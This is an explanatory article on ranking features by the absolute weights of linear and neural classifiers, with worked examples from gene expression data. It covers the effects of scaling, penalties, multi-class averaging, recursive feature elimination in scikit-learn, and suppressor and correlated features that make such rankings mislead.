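# Feature importance from classifier weights: how absolute-weight scores work and when they mislead

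## What a weight is and what "importance" can mean

Feature importance scores rank the inputs of a trained model by how much each one matters. A feature is one measured input, such as the expression level of one gene (roughly, how much of that gene's RNA a tissue sample contains). One of the simplest scoring methods uses only the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. It averages the absolute values of each feature's weights, then sorts the features by that average. Biologists can use this method to turn a classifier, a model that assigns samples to classes such as "tumour" and "healthy", into a list of genes to study further.

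Suppose a laboratory has measured 20,000 genes in 40 patients, 20 with a disease and 20 without. An analyst standardises the data, rescaling each gene to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the patients, and then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier has at least one weight per gene, a learned number that multiplies the gene's value. A gene's absolute-weight score is the average of the absolute values of its weights. The analyst sorts the genes by this score and lists the top 50 in a table. Each gene in the table also gets a direction label, which is "up" if the gene's mean is higher in the sick patients than in the healthy ones and "down" if it is lower. A row might read "gene 7,312, score 0.031, up".

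That row combines two calculations. The score comes from the absolute values of the weights, so weights of +0.031 and −0.031 give the same score. The label comes from the mean difference (the gene's average in one class minus its average in the other), which doesn't require training a classifier.

Versions of the score are common in published papers. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression Profiling*, include it among the rankings they compare on cancer data, though they take the direction from the sign of the weight, not from the means. *Flexible Data Trimming Improves Performance of Global Machine Learning Methods* applies it to gene expression in cancer patients who did or did not respond to treatment, using one absolute coefficient per gene for a linear model and a sum of absolute first-layer weights for a neural network. Yang and Chen (2025),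 in *MOTGNN*, rank candidate disease markers by the same kind of sum. The labelled table is just as common. In *Bioinformatics strategies and biomarker refinement using high-throughput transcriptome data in transplantation*, the top entry is a gene marked "Up", with a mean of 9.43 in patients with organ rejection and 8.32 in those without. The layout is the same, but the genes are ranked by how many of 200 classifiers selected them.

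### The models behind the weights

The basic building block is the linear score. For a patient with features $x_1, \dots, x_p$ it is

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p + b,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $b$ is a constant. Logistic regression turns this score into a probability:

$$P(\text{disease} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}.$$

A score of 0 means a probability of one half. If gene $j$ rises by one standard deviation and every other gene stays the same, the score changes by $w_j$ and the odds of disease are multiplied by $e^{w_j}$. For a weight of 0.031, the odds increase by about 3%.

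With more than two classes, the model learns one linear score $s_c$ per class, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(\text{class } c \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)}}.$$

Each gene now has one weight $w_{cj}$ for each of the $C$ classes, and this is where the averaging comes in. Bontonou and colleagues use

$$I_j = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} |w_{cj}|.$$

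The score averages absolute values because a gene with a weight of +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for another would otherwise score zero. *Exploring Neural Networks and Related Visualization Techniques in Gene Expression Data* gives the same reason for averaging absolute values of another kind of gene score, namely that strongly positive and strongly negative values both indicate a large contribution.

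A neural network with one hidden layer puts an intermediate step between the genes and the score. Each of its $H$ hidden units computes its own weighted sum of the genes and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The score is then a weighted sum of the hidden units:

$$h_u = \max(0,\; v_{u1}x_1 + \dots + v_{up}x_p + a_u), \qquad s(x) = r_1h_1 + \dots + r_Hh_H + b.$$

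Each gene $j$ here has $H$ weights, $v_{1j}$ to $v_{Hj}$, and its first-layer score is the average or sum of their absolute values. The score does not include the weights $r_u$, which carry the result onward from the hidden units.

The gradient extends the idea of a weight to models that aren't linear. The gradient with respect to feature $j$, written $\partial s/\partial x_j$, is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model it equals $w_j$ for every patient, but in the network it can differ between patients because it is the sum of $r_uv_{uj}$ over only those hidden units that are above zero for a given patient.

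Training means choosing the weights that minimise the prediction error on the known samples. With far more genes than patients, many sets of weights fit equally well, and analysts usually add a penalty on large weights to the error:

$$\text{L2: } \lambda\sum_j w_j^2 \qquad\qquad \text{L1: } \lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. L2 shrinks all the weights but rarely makes any exactly zero, while L1 sets many to zero. When Bontonou and colleagues trained logistic regression to separate breast tumours from healthy tissue, the L1 version had on average 99 non-zero parameters out of 13,947. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in the two classes) was 99.7%, against 98.5% with L2. Thousands of genes can therefore have zero importance in one model and non-zero importance in another that predicts almost equally well.

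### Four meanings of importance

People who call a gene important may mean quite different things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts these meanings by what would make a feature irrelevant, and its scheme reduces to four questions.

- Does the fitted function respond to the feature? The feature is irrelevant if changing it, with the others fixed, never changes the model's output.
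- Would prediction lose anything without the feature? The feature is irrelevant if the best model of a given kind trained without it has the same expected error as the best model trained with it.
- Is the feature associated with the class? The feature is irrelevant if knowing its value says nothing about which class a sample belongs to.
- Does the feature cause the class? The feature is irrelevant if an intervention that sets it to a different value would leave the outcome unchanged.

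Different users need answers to different questions. An engineer who checks a model for faults needs the fitted function, and a hospital that wants a cheaper test needs to know which measurements it can drop. Biologists looking for disease mechanisms usually want associations, and a drug company needs to know causes. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that users routinely expect importance scores to help them check models, make discoveries and choose intervention targets. They argue that all three tasks require information about how the data arose, which the scores do not contain.

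All four answers differ in a small example that combines two cases from Raskutti and colleagues. Gene A drives gene B, with some random variation. A patient has the disease exactly when B is above its average. Gene B also switches on gene C, which follows B perfectly but has no effect on the disease. Suppose training produces the score ½B + ½C, with B and C each measured from its average. This score classifies every patient correctly.

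| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-weight score | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Does the fitted function respond to it? | no | yes | yes |
| Would a retrained model predict worse without it? | no | no | no |
| Is it associated with the disease? | yes | yes | yes |
| Would changing it change the disease? | yes | yes | no |

The absolute-weight score matches only the row about the fitted function. In a linear model it always matches that row, since a weight of zero means that the function ignores the feature. A laboratory that used the score to choose treatment targets would pass over gene A, which is a good target, and might spend its budget on gene C, even though blocking that gene would achieve nothing.

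Causes are the hardest of the four to get from patient data. If an experimenter assigned the values of a gene at random, association and causation would coincide, as Raskutti and colleagues prove, but nobody assigns gene expression at random in a patient cohort. Porcu, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially expressed genes reflect disease-induced rather than disease-causing changes in the transcriptome*, used inherited genetic variants as a kind of natural experiment to separate the effect of a trait on gene expression from the reverse effect. Among genes in blood whose expression correlated with body mass index (above 0.1 in absolute value), they attributed 83% of the correlation to confounders (outside factors that influence both), 17% to the effect of body mass on gene expression, and 0% to the effect of gene expression on body mass. These estimates come from whole blood and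 depend on the usual assumptions about genetic variants as instruments, so other tissues may look different. Even so, they are a strong reason not to read a list of associated genes as a list of causes.

### Marginal and conditional association

The word "associated" in the third question has two senses of its own. Marginal association is the relation between one feature and the class when all other features are ignored. Conditional association is the relation that remains when the other features are held fixed. In symbols, with $y$ for the class and $x_{-j}$ for all features except $j$, the two are absent when

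$$P(y \mid x_j) = P(y) \quad \text{(no marginal association)}, \qquad P(y \mid x_j, x_{-j}) = P(y \mid x_{-j}) \quad \text{(no conditional association)}.$$

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which of them are related to the disease (a marginal question) or whether one is still worth measuring once the others are known (a conditional question). In the three-gene example, every gene has a marginal association with the disease but none has a conditional one, because B and C can each replace the other and A adds nothing to either.

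A feature can also help predict the class without having a marginal association with it. Ewald and colleagues give an example with two independent features, each on or off with equal probability, and a class that is positive when exactly one of them is on. Knowing one feature leaves the chance of a positive at one half, so neither has a marginal association with the class, but knowing both determines the class. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at a time.

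A weight in a linear model measures a conditional relation, which can have the opposite sign from the marginal one. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, predicts the wages of 534 American workers surveyed in 1985. In a plain plot, wages rise with age. In the fitted model, the coefficient for age is negative because the model also includes years of experience, which are strongly correlated with age, so the coefficient compares workers of different ages with the same experience and education. Both results are correct, but a table of top genes with direction labels combines a score derived from conditional weights with a label derived from marginal means, usually without a note that they differ.

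How much the two kinds of association differ depends on the data, and omics data are a difficult case. They measure thousands of features per sample, such as transcripts (the RNA copies of genes), proteins, metabolites or microbes. In *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, Rahnenführer, De Bin and colleagues (2023) list the typical problems: many more variables than standard methods can handle, systematic differences between laboratory batches, and studies that are often too small, which they consider an important reason why many results fail to reproduce. Yang and Chen's colorectal cancer data have typical dimensions, with 332 samples and 20,531 gene expression features, which preprocessing reduced to 2,000 before training.

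Omics features are also strongly correlated with each other. In a set of 461 breast tumours with 300 selected molecular features, Raskutti and colleagues found that the median correlation between a feature and its most strongly correlated partner was 0.72. Nearly every feature in such data can also be marginally associated with the class. Bontonou and colleagues found that around 90% of some 14,000 genes differed significantly in mean between breast tumours and healthy breast tissue. When almost every gene is associated with the class, a list of 50 must have been chosen by some criterion other than the presence of an association, and the reader needs to know that criterion.

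### What the recipe assumes

Treating a ranking by absolute weight as a ranking by importance requires several assumptions, whichever of the four meanings of importance the reader has in mind.

1. The features are on comparable scales. A weight is an amount of score per unit of the feature, so it changes when the unit changes. Standardisation is the usual remedy, and *engGNN* (2026), which ranks genes by the first-layer weights of a neural network, applies it for exactly this purpose.
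2. Each feature has one weight, or several that an average can fairly represent. This holds for logistic regression with two classes. With several classes or a hidden layer, the average merges numbers that may have opposite signs and that may matter to very different degrees further along in the model.
3. No feature is strongly correlated with another. Haufe and colleagues point out that the standard reading of linear models tacitly assumes independent features. Without independence, features can share a weight among themselves, and a feature unrelated to the class can earn a weight by cancelling noise in another (a suppressor).
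4. The response is linear. One number per feature can describe the model only if a given change in the feature has the same effect on the score at every starting value and in every patient.
5. The estimates are stable. Another 40 patients from the same population, or another random starting point for the training, should give roughly the same weights and therefore roughly the same top 50.

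## Ranking features by absolute weight in a linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier meets two of these assumptions automatically, because it has a single weight per feature and a linear response. If the features are also standardised and uncorrelated, and the sample is large enough to estimate the weights well, the absolute weight is a sensible measure of importance.

### The best case

In logistic regression, the weight of a standardised gene is the change in the log-odds of disease per standard deviation of that gene. A standard deviation is a typical amount of variation for each gene, so the weights of standardised genes are directly comparable.

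Correlation matters because a weight describes what happens when one gene changes and the others stay fixed, and correlated genes rarely vary that way. When the genes are uncorrelated, the variance of the score across patients splits into one term per gene:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_p^2.$$

A gene with a weight of 0.6 accounts for four times as much of this variance as a gene with a weight of 0.3 or −0.3.

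Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, justify the score in another way, by estimating how much the training cost $J$ would rise if a feature's weight were set to zero. At the minimum of $J$ the slope is zero, so the rise depends on the curvature:

$$\Delta J_j \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial w_j^2}\,w_j^2.$$

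This formula is exact for a model that minimises the sum of squared errors over $n$ samples. With standardised features, the second derivative is $2n$ for every feature, so removing feature $j$ increases the error by $n w_j^2$, and removing the features with the smallest absolute weights increases it least. The formula holds the other weights fixed, but if the features are uncorrelated, retraining wouldn't change those weights. The loss in logistic regression isn't quadratic, so the argument is only approximate for that model.

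The weight can also agree with the mean difference. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical linear classifier, sets its weights to

$$w = S^{-1}(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}),$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ contain the feature means in the two classes and $S$ describes how the features vary together within the classes. If they are uncorrelated within the classes, $S$ is diagonal, and each weight is just the feature's own mean difference divided by its own within-class scatter $S_{jj}$. The sign of the weight then always matches the direction label. Guyon and colleagues add that features are usually correlated in practice, so the diagonal version of $S$ is not valid.

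### Units and scaling

Suppose a classifier includes a protein measured in grams per litre, with a weight of 0.8. If the laboratory switches to milligrams per litre, every value becomes 1,000 times larger, and a weight of 0.0008 gives the same predictions. Retraining without a penalty on the weights will produce that weight. The protein may then drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom, even though the model's predictions are the same for every patient.

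With a penalty, the change of units alters the predictions too. A least-squares model with one feature is enough to show this. Let the feature have standard deviation $\sigma$, let $r$ be the change in the prediction per standard deviation when there is no penalty, and let training minimise the mean squared error plus $\lambda w^2$. The result is

$$w = \frac{r\sigma}{\sigma^2+\lambda}, \qquad \text{effect per standard deviation} = w\sigma = r\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda}.$$

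With $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the penalty halves the feature's effect on the predictions, and the weight is $r/2$. If the same feature is measured in thousandths of the original unit, $\sigma = 1{,}000$ and the penalty has almost no effect. The feature's effect on the predictions nearly doubles, to almost $r$, but its weight falls to about $r/1{,}000$, which cuts its score by a factor of about 500.

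If a classifier was trained without a penalty on its weights, an analyst can correct the ranking for the features' units afterwards by multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation. This correction isn't enough for a penalised classifier, because the units have already changed the fitted model. scikit-learn's user guide *Linear Models* recommends standardising features before fitting its penalised generalised linear models, so that the penalty applies equally to all features.

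Not every rescaling has this effect. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) describes two alternatives to standardisation. Min-max scaling subtracts a feature's smallest value and divides by its range, so that every feature runs from 0 to 1. Max-abs scaling only divides by the largest absolute value. Both are common for data that consist mostly of zeros, because they leave the zeros of an on-off feature in place.

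Min-max scaling gives all features the same range but not the same standard deviation. Take two uncorrelated microbes, each recorded as present (1) or absent (0). Microbe A is present in half the patients and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Microbe B is present in a tenth of them and has a standard deviation of 0.3. Min-max scaling leaves both unchanged. If each has an unpenalised effect of 0.3 per standard deviation, the formula above gives these weights:

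| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Weight of microbe A | Weight of microbe B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Without a penalty, microbe B ranks first because it needs a larger weight to produce the same effect per standard deviation as the other microbe. With a strong penalty it ranks second, because larger weights are penalised more. After standardisation, the two microbes would tie at every penalty strength.

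Standardisation is also a choice. In the unpenalised model, carrying microbe B adds 1.00 to a patient's score and carrying microbe A adds 0.60, and a doctor might care more about that comparison than about standard deviations. Standardisation also stretches a gene that hardly varies, perhaps only through measurement error, to the same spread as any other gene. Outliers are another problem because they inflate the standard deviation. In their colon cancer data, Guyon and colleagues took logarithms, normalised both samples and genes, and then applied an arctangent function to pull in extreme values.

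### Averaging over classes

With more than two classes, Bontonou and colleagues score a gene by $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c|w_{cj}|$, the average of its absolute weights over the $C$ classes. This average has a problem that the two-class score doesn't have, because different sets of weights can define the same softmax model. Add a constant $a$ to gene $j$'s weight in every class. Each class score rises by $ax_j$, and the probabilities become

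$$\frac{e^{s_c(x)+ax_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)+ax_j}} = \frac{e^{ax_j}\,e^{s_c(x)}}{e^{ax_j}\sum_k e^{s_k(x)}} = \frac{e^{s_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)}}.$$

In a three-class classifier, a gene with weights (3, 3, 3) and a gene with weights (0, 0, 0) both have no effect on any prediction, but the first has a score of 3 and the second a score of 0.

An L2 penalty removes the ambiguity. Since the constant doesn't affect the prediction error, training is free to choose the $a$ that makes the penalty smallest:

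$$\frac{d}{da}\sum_{c}(w_{cj}+a)^2 = 2\sum_c (w_{cj}+a) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a=-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c w_{cj}.$$

The best constant is minus the average of a feature's weights across the classes, which makes those weights sum to zero, so (3, 3, 3) becomes (0, 0, 0). *Multinomial / softmax classification*, a manual page for the penalised-model package skein, describes the same redundancy, which the package removes by penalising the L2 norm of each feature's weights.

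An L1 penalty selects a different version, in which each gene's median weight is zero. The choice of version can reverse a ranking even when the predictions are identical. For example, gene D might have weights (3, 0, 0) and gene E weights (1.7, 0, −1.7). Both have a median of zero, and their scores are 1.00 and 1.13, so gene E ranks first. In the version that sums to zero, gene D has weights (2, −1, −1) and a score of 1.33, while gene E's weights and score are unchanged, so gene D ranks first. Subtracting each gene's average weight across classes before taking absolute values avoids the problem. The difference between a gene's weights in two classes is also safe to report because the constant cancels. This difference is the change in the log-odds of one class against the other per standard deviation.

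### Averaging over folds and random seeds

Analysts often train the same kind of classifier several times and average the results. In cross-validation, they divide the samples into parts called folds and train one model for each fold, leaving that fold out. They may also repeat the training with different random seeds, which set the starting weights. There are then two ways to combine a feature's weights $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(K)}$ from $K$ models:

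$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|w^{(k)}| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Big|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}w^{(k)}\Big|.$$

If one model gives a gene a weight of +1 and another gives it −1, the mean of the absolute values is 1 and the absolute value of the mean is 0. Opposite signs are useful across classes because they show that the gene favours one class over another, but across repeated models of the same class they show that the direction of the gene's effect is inconsistent.

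Taking absolute values first also gives pure noise a positive score. If a gene's weight varies around zero from model to model, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, its expected absolute value is

$$s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,s.$$

If a noise gene's weight is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, averaging its absolute weight over more models gives a more precise score, but that score converges to about $0.8s$, not zero. Taking the absolute value of the mean weight instead gives an expected score of about $0.8s/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ independent models, which shrinks toward zero as $K$ grows. With ten independent models and $s=1$, the noise gene's expected score is 0.8 under the first method and 0.25 under the second. A gene whose weight is always 0.5 scores 0.5 under both, so only the first method ranks the noise gene higher.

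Another reason to average the signed weights of linear models is that averaging the scores of $K$ linear models gives a linear model whose weights are the averages of the originals. The absolute value of a feature's mean weight is therefore its absolute weight in a usable classifier, whereas the mean of its absolute weights generally isn't. With several classes, it makes sense to average the signed weights over models within each class first, then take absolute values and average over classes.

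Repeated training captures only part of the uncertainty in a feature ranking. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their samples, so the models are far from independent. Changing the random seed doesn't change the data. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one best set of weights, so every seed should give nearly the same result if training runs long enough. Bontonou and colleagues trained each of their models ten times from different starting weights, but they kept the ten rankings separate and measured how many top genes each pair had in common, which preserves disagreement that averaging would hide.

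### Recursive feature elimination

A single ranking estimates the effect of removing one feature at a time. It can be a poor guide to removing thousands at once, since the remaining weights may change a great deal when the model is retrained, especially if correlated genes had divided a weight among themselves. Guyon and colleagues therefore proposed recursive feature elimination, which retrains the classifier after every removal. They used a linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that places the boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest possible margin on either side. The procedure is:

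1. Standardise the features and train the SVM on all of them.
2. Compute $w_j^2$ for each feature. Squaring gives the same order as the absolute value.
3. Remove the feature with the smallest $w_j^2$.
4. Retrain on the remaining features and repeat until none are left.
5. Rank the features in reverse order of removal, so that the last survivor comes first.

Removing several features per round saves time but ranks only groups of features. On leukaemia data with 7,129 genes, Guyon and colleagues first cut the list to 4,096 and then halved it each time, reaching a single gene in 13 rounds.

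The task was to distinguish two types of leukaemia, with 38 training samples and 34 test samples. An SVM trained on all the genes classified 29 of the test samples correctly. With either the top 16 or the top 8 genes from recursive elimination, it classified all 34 correctly. For comparison, Guyon and colleagues ranked the genes by mean difference divided by the sum of the two classes' standard deviations. The top 16 and top 8 genes from that ranking gave 32 and 31 correct. The differences were only two or three patients, and their statistical test on the error rates gave only 84.1% confidence that the SVM genes were better. The rankings differed much more, with at most a quarter of the genes shared in lists of 16 or fewer.

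This is partly because the mean-difference ranking selected genes that carried much the same information, while recursive elimination selected genes that complemented each other. Guyon and colleagues warn that the genes eliminated last are not necessarily the most relevant individually, and that only the subset as a whole is optimal in some sense. The ranking wasn't designed for choosing a single top gene to study alone.

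Guyon and colleagues' second dataset shows that a high rank can reflect something other than the disease. It contained 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissue samples, and the normal samples tended to contain more muscle. When they trained on 31 of the samples, both methods ranked a smooth-muscle gene first, so the classifiers were separating tissues by composition. When they trained on all 62, the highest-ranked smooth-muscle gene was 41st under recursive elimination and 5th under the mean-difference ranking, so retraining helped only with more data.

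The original procedure handles two classes. *MSVM-RFE* (2007) notes that several groups extended it by running a separate elimination for each class against the rest, and that genes selected to separate one class may reduce accuracy in separating another. Another solution is to train one model for all classes and combine each feature's weights into a single score before eliminating any features.

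### The rules in scikit-learn

Scikit-learn takes this second approach. It offers two tools for selecting features by weight, `SelectFromModel` and `RFE` (recursive feature elimination), and they combine the classes differently. The shared code in scikit-learn's *_base.py* contains both rules:

$$\text{SelectFromModel: } \sum_{c}|w_{cj}| \qquad\qquad \text{RFE: } \sum_c w_{cj}^2.$$

The sum of absolute values ranks features in the same order as the average used by Bontonou and colleagues, since the two differ only by the factor $C$. The sum of squares can produce a different order, because a single large weight adds more to it than many small weights with the same total absolute value.

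The largest multi-class task that Bontonou and colleagues studied had 33 tumour types. In a hypothetical classifier for that many types, gene F is a marker of one type, with a weight of 0.97 for that type and −0.03 for each of the others. Gene G has a weight of +0.1 for 16 types, −0.1 for another 16 and 0 for the last.

| Rule | Gene F | Gene G | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of absolute weights (Bontonou and colleagues) | 0.06 | 0.10 | G |
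| Sum of absolute weights (`SelectFromModel`) | 1.93 | 3.20 | G |
| Sum of squared weights (`RFE`) | 0.97 | 0.32 | F |

A researcher looking for markers of particular tumour types would want gene F, which the two absolute-value rules rank second. With two classes the rankings agree, because logistic regression then has one weight per feature.

`SelectFromModel` trains the classifier once, computes the scores and keeps every feature whose score reaches a threshold. According to scikit-learn's *_from_model.py*, the default threshold is the mean score, or 0.00001 for a model with an L1 penalty, where the aim is to drop the zero weights. In the file's example, a logistic regression has weights of −0.3252, 0.8345 and 0.4976. The mean absolute weight is about 0.552, so only the second feature is kept. The user can set another threshold or a maximum number of features, and can replace the sum over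 classes with another norm, such as the largest absolute weight in any class.

Scikit-learn's `RFE` follows the procedure of Guyon and colleagues, whom its documentation cites. By default, it removes one feature per round and stops when half of the features remain. The remaining features all share rank 1, so a user who wants a complete ranking has to set `RFE` to keep only one feature.

If the user chooses to remove a fraction of the features per round, scikit-learn's *_rfe.py* converts that fraction into a fixed number once, based on the original number of features. With 7,129 genes, a fraction of 0.5 and a target of one gene, it removes 3,564 genes in the first round and another 3,564 in the second. The classifier is therefore retrained only once between 7,129 genes and 1, compared with twelve times in Guyon's repeated halving.

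Ties are common when an L1 penalty sets thousands of weights to zero. The scikit-learn release notes *Version 1.9* (2026) report that `RFE` now breaks ties consistently from run to run. It breaks them by column order, so when many weights are zero, part of the ranking may reflect only how the columns were arranged.

Neither tool rescales the features or subtracts the average weight across classes, so the analyst has to standardise the data beforehand and, for a multi-class model without an L2 penalty, centre the weights. Both tools accept a user-written function that extracts the weights from the trained model, and that function can also centre them.

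## Correlated features and features that only cancel noise

When features are correlated, a classifier can give a large weight to a feature that is unrelated to the class, or a negative weight to one that is higher in sick patients. Both occur even in the best possible classifier for very simple data, so neither is a sign of bad training. Fisher's linear discriminant, also called linear discriminant analysis (LDA), lets us calculate such weights by hand.

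### Two correlated genes

Suppose the features follow a normal distribution in each class, with means $\mu^+$ in sick patients and $\mu^-$ in healthy ones. Suppose also that both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how each pair of features varies together. The evidence for disease in a patient's measurements $x$ is the log of the ratio of the two densities:

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid +)}{p(x\mid -)} = -\tfrac12 (x-\mu^+)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu^+)+\tfrac12 (x-\mu^-)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu^-).$$

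The terms that are quadratic in $x$ cancel, because the classes share $\Sigma$. What remains is a linear score:

$$d^\top\Sigma^{-1}x+\text{constant},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}d,\quad d=\mu^+-\mu^-.$$

On data of this kind, no classifier makes fewer errors on average.

Now take two genes that each have a standard deviation of 1 within the classes and a within-class correlation of 0.8. Inverting the covariance matrix gives

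$$w=\frac{1}{1-0.8^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}d_1\\d_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the mean of gene 1 is higher by 1 in sick patients and the mean of gene 2 is the same in both classes, the weights are 2.78 and −2.22. Gene 2 is a pure suppressor, meaning it has no relation to the class by itself. A patient may have a high value of gene 1 because of the disease or something harmless that raises both genes. A high value of gene 2 makes the harmless cause more likely, so the classifier subtracts gene 2. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, gene 1 alone classifies 69% correctly, gene 2 alone 50%, and the two together 80%.

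If the mean difference of gene 2 is 0.5, the weights are 1.67 and −0.83. Gene 2 is now higher in sick patients but counts as evidence against disease. This is because, within either class, patients with one more unit of gene 1 have on average 0.8 more of gene 2. Sick patients have on average one more unit of gene 1, so we would expect their gene 2 to be 0.8 higher, but it is only 0.5 higher. Sick patients therefore have less of gene 2 on average than healthy patients with the same value of gene 1.

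The table extends the example to larger mean differences in gene 2, with the mean difference of gene 1 fixed at 1.

| Mean difference of gene 2 | Weight of gene 1 | Weight of gene 2 | Patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.78 | −2.22 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | −0.83 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 70% |

Gene 2 has its highest absolute-weight score of the four cases in the one where it has no association with the disease. The classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal this lack of association either. Two uncorrelated genes with mean differences of 1 and 0.5 would also classify 71% of patients correctly, but their weights would be 1 and 0.5, both positive.

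The same reasoning covers any number of features. Let $\beta_j$ contain the coefficients of the best linear prediction of feature $j$ from all the others within a class, and let $v_j$ be the variance that this prediction leaves unexplained. Then

$$w_j=\frac{d_j-\beta_j^\top d_{-j}}{v_j}.$$

The numerator is the feature's actual mean difference minus the one that the other features predict for it. The weight has the opposite sign to the mean difference whenever the predicted difference has the same sign as the actual one and is larger. For two features with correlation $\rho$ and within-class standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and with $d_2$ positive, this happens when

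$$\rho\,\frac{d_1}{\sigma_1}>\frac{d_2}{\sigma_2}.$$

The typical candidate is therefore a weakly associated gene that is strongly correlated with a better marker. Standardising the data over all patients changes the size of the weights but not their signs.

Standardisation limits how high a suppressor can rank when it corrects only one feature. In units of within-class standard deviations, the ratio of its weight to the other feature's weight is $-\rho$, so its score is always the smaller of the two. This limit disappears when many features share the same noise. For example, ten genes might all rise in the disease, with half of each gene's within-class variance coming from the amount of muscle in the tissue sample and half from independent noise. An eleventh gene measures the muscle exactly and has no association with the disease. The best classifier subtracts the muscle gene once for each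 of the ten, so its weight is ten times as large as theirs. Its within-class standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$ of theirs, so in comparable units its score is about seven times as high, and it ranks first.

### Near-copies

Features that carry the same information cause the opposite error, in which useful features look unimportant. Suppose two standardised genes correlate at 0.99 with each other, and at 0.61 and 0.60 with the class, coded as a number. A least-squares model that minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty gives these weights:

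| Penalty | Weight of gene 1 | Weight of gene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| L2, $\lambda=1$ | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| L1, $\lambda=0.2$ | 0.51 | 0 |

The three models' scores have pairwise correlations of at least 0.99, so they rank patients in almost the same order. But the sign of gene 2's weight suggests the gene is harmful in one model and protective in another, and the third model doesn't use the gene.

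When two features are exact copies, the predictions depend only on the sum of their weights, $W$. An L2 penalty is lowest when the copies share $W$ equally, because it is then $W^2/2$, compared with $W^2$ when one copy has all the weight. An L1 penalty is $|W|$ for every split without opposite signs, so when two genes are near-copies, a tiny difference in fit decides which one keeps the weight. In another sample of 40 patients, the correlations with the class could easily be 0.60 for gene 1 and 0.61 for gene 2, and the L1 model would then keep gene 2 and drop gene 1.

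The dilution under an L2 penalty grows with the number of copies. If a gene would change the prediction by $r$ per standard deviation without a penalty, then each of $k$ exact copies gets the weight

$$\frac{r}{k+\lambda}.$$

With $r=0.6$ and $\lambda=1$, a single gene has a weight of 0.30, but ten copies of it have weights of 0.055 each. An uncorrelated gene with a third of the effect, $r=0.2$, has a weight of 0.10 and ranks above all ten. Recursive feature elimination would partly fix this, because the remaining copies gain weight as others are removed. Once only four copies are left, selected by chance, each has a weight of 0.12 and ranks above the weaker gene.

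Toloşi and Lengauer (2011), in *Classification with correlated features*, called this effect correlation bias. In their simulations, the importance of features in a correlated group fell as the group grew. They found it in logistic regression with an L1 penalty and also in random forests, which average many decision trees and have no such weights. Their remedy was to cluster the correlated features and select groups instead of single features. In gene expression studies, a group is often closer to what a biologist wants, since the expression levels of genes that work together tend to rise and fall together.

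Redundant features can distort a ranking badly without harming a classifier much. In *Evaluating Feature Selection for SVMs in High Dimensions*, Nilsson, Peña and colleagues simulated data with up to 5,000 features and found that none of the selection methods they tried made an SVM more accurate. They concluded that the SVM's built-in penalty was sufficient. An analyst who checks only accuracy therefore has little reason to suspect that redundant features have lowered an important pathway's rank.

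More data would remove the effect of chance, but not the whole problem. In *A Theoretical Characterization of Linear SVM-Based Feature Selection*, Hardin, Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2004) studied linear SVMs with unlimited samples. They distinguished three kinds of feature. A strongly relevant feature carries information about the class that all the other features together lack. A weakly relevant feature also carries information, but other features can replace it. An irrelevant feature adds nothing, whichever other features are known. They proved that the SVM gives irrelevant features zero weight, but they also found cases in which strongly relevant features get zero weight and weakly relevant ones do not.

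An SVM can give zero weight to a strongly relevant feature. This happens in the earlier exclusive-or example, where the class is positive when exactly one of two on-off features is on. Neither feature can replace the other, but no linear score does better on these data than a constant, so the penalty drives both weights to zero. The guarantee about irrelevant features does not cover suppressors. A pure suppressor improves the prediction once the feature it corrects is known, so by this definition it is relevant, and usually strongly so.

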